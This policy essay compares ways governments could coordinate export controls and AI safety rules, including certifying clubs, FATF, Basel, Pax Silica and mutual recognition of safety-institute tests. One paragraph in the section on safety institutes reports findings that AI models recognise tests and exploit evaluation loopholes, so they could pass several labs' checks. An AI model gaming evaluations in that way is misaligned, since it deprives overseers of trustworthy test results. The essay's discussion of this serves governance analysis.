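Governments have so far coordinated technology controls in four ways: consensus decisions under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 2023 deal among three supplier countries, Washington's 2024 licence exception for allies with equivalent controls, and the application of American law abroad, which the MATCH Act would extend after a fixed deadline. Researchers have proposed another design for AI safety, in which a club of countries certifies national regulators and restricts trade with countries whose regulators fail certification.

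| Design | Who must agree | Checks on compliance | Cost of defecting | Speed of change | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus regime | Every member | Members report some of their own licences | Little beyond criticism | One to three years | Exporters in the strictest countries |
| Small supplier coalition | The few countries that make the item | Informal contacts, trade figures | Partners' anger, possible collapse of the deal | Months | The coalition's own suppliers |
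| Exemption for equivalent rules | One country sets the terms, and each ally chooses | The exempting country compares legal texts | Loss of the exemption | Months, at each ally's pace | Exporters in countries that match |
| Extraterritorial backstop | Only the country that claims jurisdiction | Its own licensing officers and investigators | Penalties, loss of its technology | Days to months | Mostly foreign firms |
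| Market-access club | The founders, then each applicant | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade with every member | Depends on the club's board | Firms in uncertified countries, and members' own customers |

Consensus regimes vary more than the table suggests. Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* compares the four that now exist. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, works more efficiently because it has never admitted Russia or China, but both countries can sell what its members refuse to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes both countries, and its decisions have always lagged behind the technology. In 2016 China blocked India's application to join. The paper recommends that like-minded suppliers set up their own mechanism alongside the regimes, with stricter criteria and more precise control lists.

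Supplier coalitions suit goods that few countries make. Reinsch wrote for CSIS that chipmaking tools met this condition in 2023, but that other technologies might have many more producers. A coalition that leaves out a capable producer has the same weakness as a unilateral control, which a former Commerce Department official compared to "damming half the river". A backstop can cover the missing producer, but it gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts from their products. CSIS saw early signs of this in 2023, before the latest American rules made removing those parts nearly pointless for toolmakers.

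### When alignment pays

An invented example shows what each design has to achieve. Suppose an ally gains 5 by selling what its partners ban, and loses 8 if they shut it out of their markets. If the probability of exclusion is p, selling brings the ally 5 − 8p on average, while aligning brings it nothing. Alignment therefore pays only if p is above 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5 percent. If the partners pay the ally 2 for aligning, p only has to exceed 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5 percent. In general:

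required probability of exclusion = (gain from selling − compensation) ÷ loss from exclusion

Exclusion happens only if the partners detect the sales and then carry out their threat, so p is the probability of detection multiplied by the probability that they act once they have found out. The table shows how high the second probability must be.

| Chance of detection | Needed without compensation | Needed with compensation of 2 |
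|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 47% |
| 60% | Impossible | 62.5% |
| 30% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the chance of detection is below 62.5 percent, no threat works without compensation, however credible. Partners can easily spot sales of lithography machines in company accounts and customs figures. They would find it much harder to notice that an ally's officials had approved a doubtful licence or accepted a careless safety test.

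The 37.5 percent figure applies when an ally that sells never receives the compensation. If it can sell in secret and keep the compensation until its partners shut it out, the required probability rises to 50 percent. Partners would do better to pay in instalments, after each check.

Slow punishment also weakens the threat. Suppose the figures are yearly and exclusion is certain to come eventually. Over ten years the ally gains 50 from selling and loses 8 for every year it is shut out, so exclusion has to start within three years and nine months to deter it. The loss of 8 also assumes that all the partners join in. If partners who account for half of that loss keep trading, the ally loses only 4 a year and should sell even if the others are certain to exclude it.

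Exclusion also hurts the partners that impose it, so the Dutch have reason to doubt that Washington would cut off ASML. Threats of exclusion work better when the ally has little to gain from selling, as with South Korean sales to Russia in 2022.

An ally may also want the control to succeed. If it values its own contribution to security at 3, it gains only a net 2 from selling, and a 25 percent chance of exclusion is enough to deter it. Persuasion can therefore be as effective as payment. But if the ally expects another country to backfill the sales, holding back adds nothing to its security, and the required chance of exclusion returns to 62.5 percent.

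### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to discourage countries from defecting. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI, meaning all systems except those states build for military or intelligence purposes. It would then audit whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The organisation would certify countries, while national regulators would still license and inspect companies.

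The standards could require a licence for each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for each of the largest AI firms, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. These data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms and would have to report customers training frontier models. The suggested model threshold now looks low, at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's.

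Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certification. Governments usually have to organise to punish a defector, but under this rule exclusion would happen by default unless they organised to prevent it.

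In the payoff example, automatic bans would make partners more likely to act once they detected a violation, but would also make the club harder to launch. Trager and colleagues concede that founders would need more political will to accept mandatory bans than voluntary ones, and that the departure of one large market could start a chain of exits. However, Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players would be enough to start the club, because their trade rules would give others a reason to join.

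Shipping and aviation already work in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits countries but cannot punish them. Other countries' ports can detain or refuse ships from a country that fails, and the threat of delays keeps governments attentive. In aviation, American officials assess whether foreign regulators meet international standards, and can bar airlines from countries whose regulators don't. Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and pilot training explain much of that improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how much the audits contributed.

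Physical goods are easier to stop than software, but inspecting a washing machine doesn't reveal whether its designers used an AI model from a certified country. Importers would need records tracing every AI system in the supply chain, like those that trace certified timber from forest to shop. It would be simpler to start with direct sales of AI models and services.

Audits could also leak secrets. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a firewall, so that international staff never inspect the leading laboratories themselves. But the organisation would still need to know roughly how efficient the best training methods had become to set a sensible computing threshold, information that companies and their governments guard.

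The bans would also have to comply with trade law. Trager and colleagues consider them compatible in principle, since trade agreements allow measures to protect life, health and essential security. However, the bans could not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A club that certified its friends but rejected rivals with equally strict rules would have a weak legal defence.

Later proposals keep national bodies in charge but change how they coordinate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which safety institutes would audit developers above a computing threshold and could pause dangerous work. Mehta would begin with voluntary reporting by developers, in a shared format that lets regulators in several countries compare risks without seeing trade secrets.

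### Precedents in finance and tax

#### The money-laundering lists

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations, on matters such as checks on bank customers, but no treaty. Officials from other countries visit each member and assess its laws and their results, using 11 measures of effectiveness. FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", under closer monitoring, or on a "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran.

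FATF imposes no fines, but banks become more cautious about listed countries because they worry about breaking the law. IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They caution that nobody can measure money laundering well, so the improvement may be mostly on paper. FATF's own 2022 review found that countries were better at passing the laws than at making them work.

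Listing countries with lax rules would work poorly for export controls, because banks avoid such countries but Chinese fabs look for suppliers in them. Peer reviewers could still examine a sample of each ally's licence decisions, which would reveal differences that comparing control lists misses. Listing would work better for AI safety if hospitals, insurers and banks became wary of models from countries with poor testing.

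#### The global minimum tax

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to tax large multinationals at 15 percent or more in every country where they operate. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9 percent. The company's home country can collect the missing 6 percent, or €6 million. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect it. (The real calculation first deducts an allowance for staff and buildings.) The low-tax country therefore gains little from undercutting others and has reason to collect the €6 million itself. Ireland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced top-up taxes.

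The tax removes the gain from defection instead of punishing it. If partners in the payoff example could take away 4 of the 5 the ally gains by defecting, exclusion would have to be only 12.5 percent likely to deter it. Chip controls have no obvious equivalent, because only the Netherlands taxes most of ASML's profit on a Chinese order. The supplier countries could in theory pool their firms' revenue from China and share it in fixed proportions, so no country would gain by taking another's orders, but competition law and national pride would both be obstacles.

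The minimum tax also shows that a powerful country can win an exemption from shared rules. The United States never adopted the agreed rules, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. The G7 then agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the top-up taxes that foreign governments charge on profits earned outside their borders, and the wider membership accepted this in January 2026. Each country can still charge a top-up tax on the profits American subsidiaries earn within its borders.

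#### Bank capital rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. Its 1988 accord set the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The committee's standards have no legal force in a country until it writes them into its own rules. Mehta proposes the same division of labour for AI, with bodies such as the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute acting as national supervisors.

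The Basel Committee checks whether members' banking rules match its standards and publishes grades. In 2014 it rated the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU let banks hold less capital against some derivatives, but no penalty followed.

The Basel Committee agreed the last part of the Basel III reforms in 2017, and its members planned to apply it from 2022. The EU brought most of it into force in 2025. American regulators published a proposal only in 2023, and the Federal Reserve announced a much weaker version the next year after banks campaigned against it. The EU then postponed its rules on banks' trading to keep its banks competitive. If Washington or Brussels put off a costly AI safety test, the other might likewise have a reason to wait. Basel still produced broad agreement on what bank capital means and how to measure it, which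 AI regulators don't yet have for dangerous capabilities.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025, is the largest current attempt to coordinate allies on AI supply chains. It covers critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

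Other accounts give longer lists of Pax Silica's first signatories. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven countries. The shorter list is probably right because, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), Qatar and the Emirates later became the eighth and ninth signatories, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

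The Netherlands joined Pax Silica while it was opposing the MATCH Act. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) describes a non-binding declaration that imposes no financial obligations and leaves the dispute over ASML unresolved. Germany and the European Commission joined too. The declaration commits members to little, which made the group easy to enlarge but also lets a member approve any sale to China without breaking a promise.

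On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration. The ten governments proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), but left open how to carry out the commitments. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

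The ten don't include the Netherlands or Germany, so any working group they form on technology security would lack the governments that license exports by ASML and its optics supplier, Zeiss. Taiwan, which attended the 2025 launch as a guest, is also absent. Several of the ten buy AI chips for large data centres, so the group may be better placed to stop leaks of finished chips than to align controls on the machines that make them.

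Funding could eventually make membership in Pax Silica more valuable. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, that would use AI to identify suspicious shipments and speed up trusted ones. If it worked, the system would raise the chance of detecting smuggled chips, but it would not prevent sales that an ally's law permits.

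Pax Silica could make common safety rules harder to agree on. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI declaration under the initiative, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This seems to be the document that ITIF calls the AI Opportunity Statement, which had 35 signatories by August. The declaration is not binding, but a government that signed it would find it awkward to join a club that excludes countries with loose AI rules.

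### Can safety institutes rely on each other's tests?

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members share research and run joint tests, but none of them has to accept another's results.

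The closest cooperation has been between Britain and the United States, whose institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is a serious obstacle to mutual reliance, because a regulator can't tell whether a good foreign score reflects a safe model or an easier test.

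The institutes' priorities have also diverged. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Mehta notes that the American centre now concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that it can't compel companies to report incidents. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for measurement, evaluation and science.

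Mehta suggests weighting each hour of testing by how much of the model the testers could see. An hour with access to the model's weights and internal workings would count in full, and an hour with only the public interface would count as 0.2 hours, so 300 hours of testing through the interface would count as 60. Mehta also gives less weight to tests by people who aren't independent of the developer. The numbers are placeholders, but a shared scale would let a Dutch regulator judge a Japanese test without repeating it.

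A second laboratory's tests may catch few extra dangerous models if those models can recognise tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose one laboratory misses 10 percent of dangerous models and another misses 40 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get past both. But if the models that fool the better laboratory do so by recognising the test, they will probably fool the other one too, and the figure stays near 10 percent.

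Mutual reliance can also end suddenly. Foreign aviation regulators had long relied on American approval of American aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, China and the EU grounded the model before the United States did, and European officials ran their own review before they let it fly again. AI institutes could adopt similar caution from the start by accepting each other's data but making their own release decisions. Some data will stay secret, particularly on nuclear and biological risks, so a partner would have to accept some warnings without seeing the evidence.

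### One testing rule under each design

Suppose governments want a common rule on hacking ability. A developer could not release a model that scored above an agreed level for finding and exploiting software flaws until a public laboratory had tested its safeguards. Nobody knows a model's score before testing it, so regulators would need a first trigger that is easy to check. They could require a short screening test for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a full test for those that scored above the agreed level.

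**Consensus.** A Wassenaar-style body could agree on the test and the score. It could also include China, whose developers an allies-only rule would not cover. But any government could veto the rule, and the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement have already said they prefer light regulation. Developers also release new models every few months, so a score that was demanding when Wassenaar's slow process began could be routine by the time it ended. Each government could still apply the agreed rule leniently to its own developers. A consensus body would be more useful for defining terms and sharing test methods than for deciding which models may go on sale.

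**A small coalition** of the United States, Britain and the EU would cover most of the leading AI developers outside China. It would fail if Washington left, because most of those developers are American. It would also weaken as other countries caught up, so it would have to keep admitting new members. Developers have often matched each other's models within a year or so, whereas rivals have needed decades to copy ASML's machines.

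**Exemptions for equivalent tests.** The EU could accept a test by a foreign laboratory in place of its own, much as the American licence exception accepts foreign controls. This would save developers time and money but give them a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory. In the example with miss rates of 10 and 40 percent, letting developers choose could quadruple the share of dangerous models that pass. To discourage this, the EU could retest one model in five at random. If a developer gained 5 from a lenient test and a retest always exposed the leniency, the penalty would have to exceed 25 to deter the developer. The EU could threaten a penalty that large because the AI Act lets it take a model off the market.

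**An extraterritorial backstop.** The United States could make testing a condition for buying advanced American chips, wherever the data centre is. This would reach developers in dozens of countries within weeks. It would miss Chinese developers using Huawei's chips and anyone with enough chips already installed. The condition would be hard to defend abroad while testing remained voluntary for American companies. A later administration could drop it, as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Framework after four months. Allies that had relied on the condition would then have no rule of their own.

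**A certifying club** would judge how a country regulates its developers, so it could require tests before a company uses a model internally, a stage that most rules on sales miss. Its weak point is the United States. If Washington refused certification, the other members would have to shut out the American models their own companies rely on. FATF rarely faces this problem, because most of the countries it lists are small.

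A milder penalty would be easier to carry out. Members could admit models from uncertified countries after extra tests at the developer's expense, as ports inspect ships from countries with poor safety records. If the extra tests and delays cost a developer 3, and following the rule at home would have cost it 1, members would need to impose the penalty only about a third of the time to make compliance worthwhile. The same penalty would do little to stop a toolmaker that gains 5 from a Chinese order.

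### Do clubs entrench powerful states?

Critics of supplier groups say that rich countries use them to protect their lead. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have called the existing export control regimes a "cartel", according to Elcano. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily likewise accused Pax Silica's members of building "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) on India's membership in Pax Silica reports that some observers saw the initiative as a club whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The paper argues that the State Department always meant it to be more about AI than about chips.

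China offered an alternative in 2022, a UN resolution calling for universal and non-discriminatory agreements, and 88 countries voted for it. Elcano considers the cartel charge unfair and a universal regime unworkable. China also has an interest in the proposal, since it is the main target of current controls and has its own export controls.

The charge has more force against a certifying club that denies AI chips to countries outside it, because a country without chips can't build the AI industry that would earn it a say in the rules. Refusing to sell a country chips until it has a working regulator may be reasonable, but only if the country can realistically create one. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation inspect companies for governments that can't afford their own regulator, and would have it help spread the benefits of safe AI. They would also give board seats to countries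 without leading developers.

Countries with advanced AI industries may refuse to join an international body without extra influence, so its founders might have to compromise by offering them weighted votes or reserved seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. A similar rule for AI would at least let a newcomer earn a place, whereas smaller countries have no vote under an American backstop.

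Certification also gives countries a way to join that political alliances don't offer. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates left FATF's grey list in 2024 after changing their laws and enforcement. Unequal treatment of members is a harder objection to answer. FATF suspended Russia in 2023 over the war in Ukraine. It has never grey-listed the United States, although its reviewers found in 2016 that American rules on disclosing companies' real owners failed its standard. Congress passed a law in 2021 to close that gap, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.
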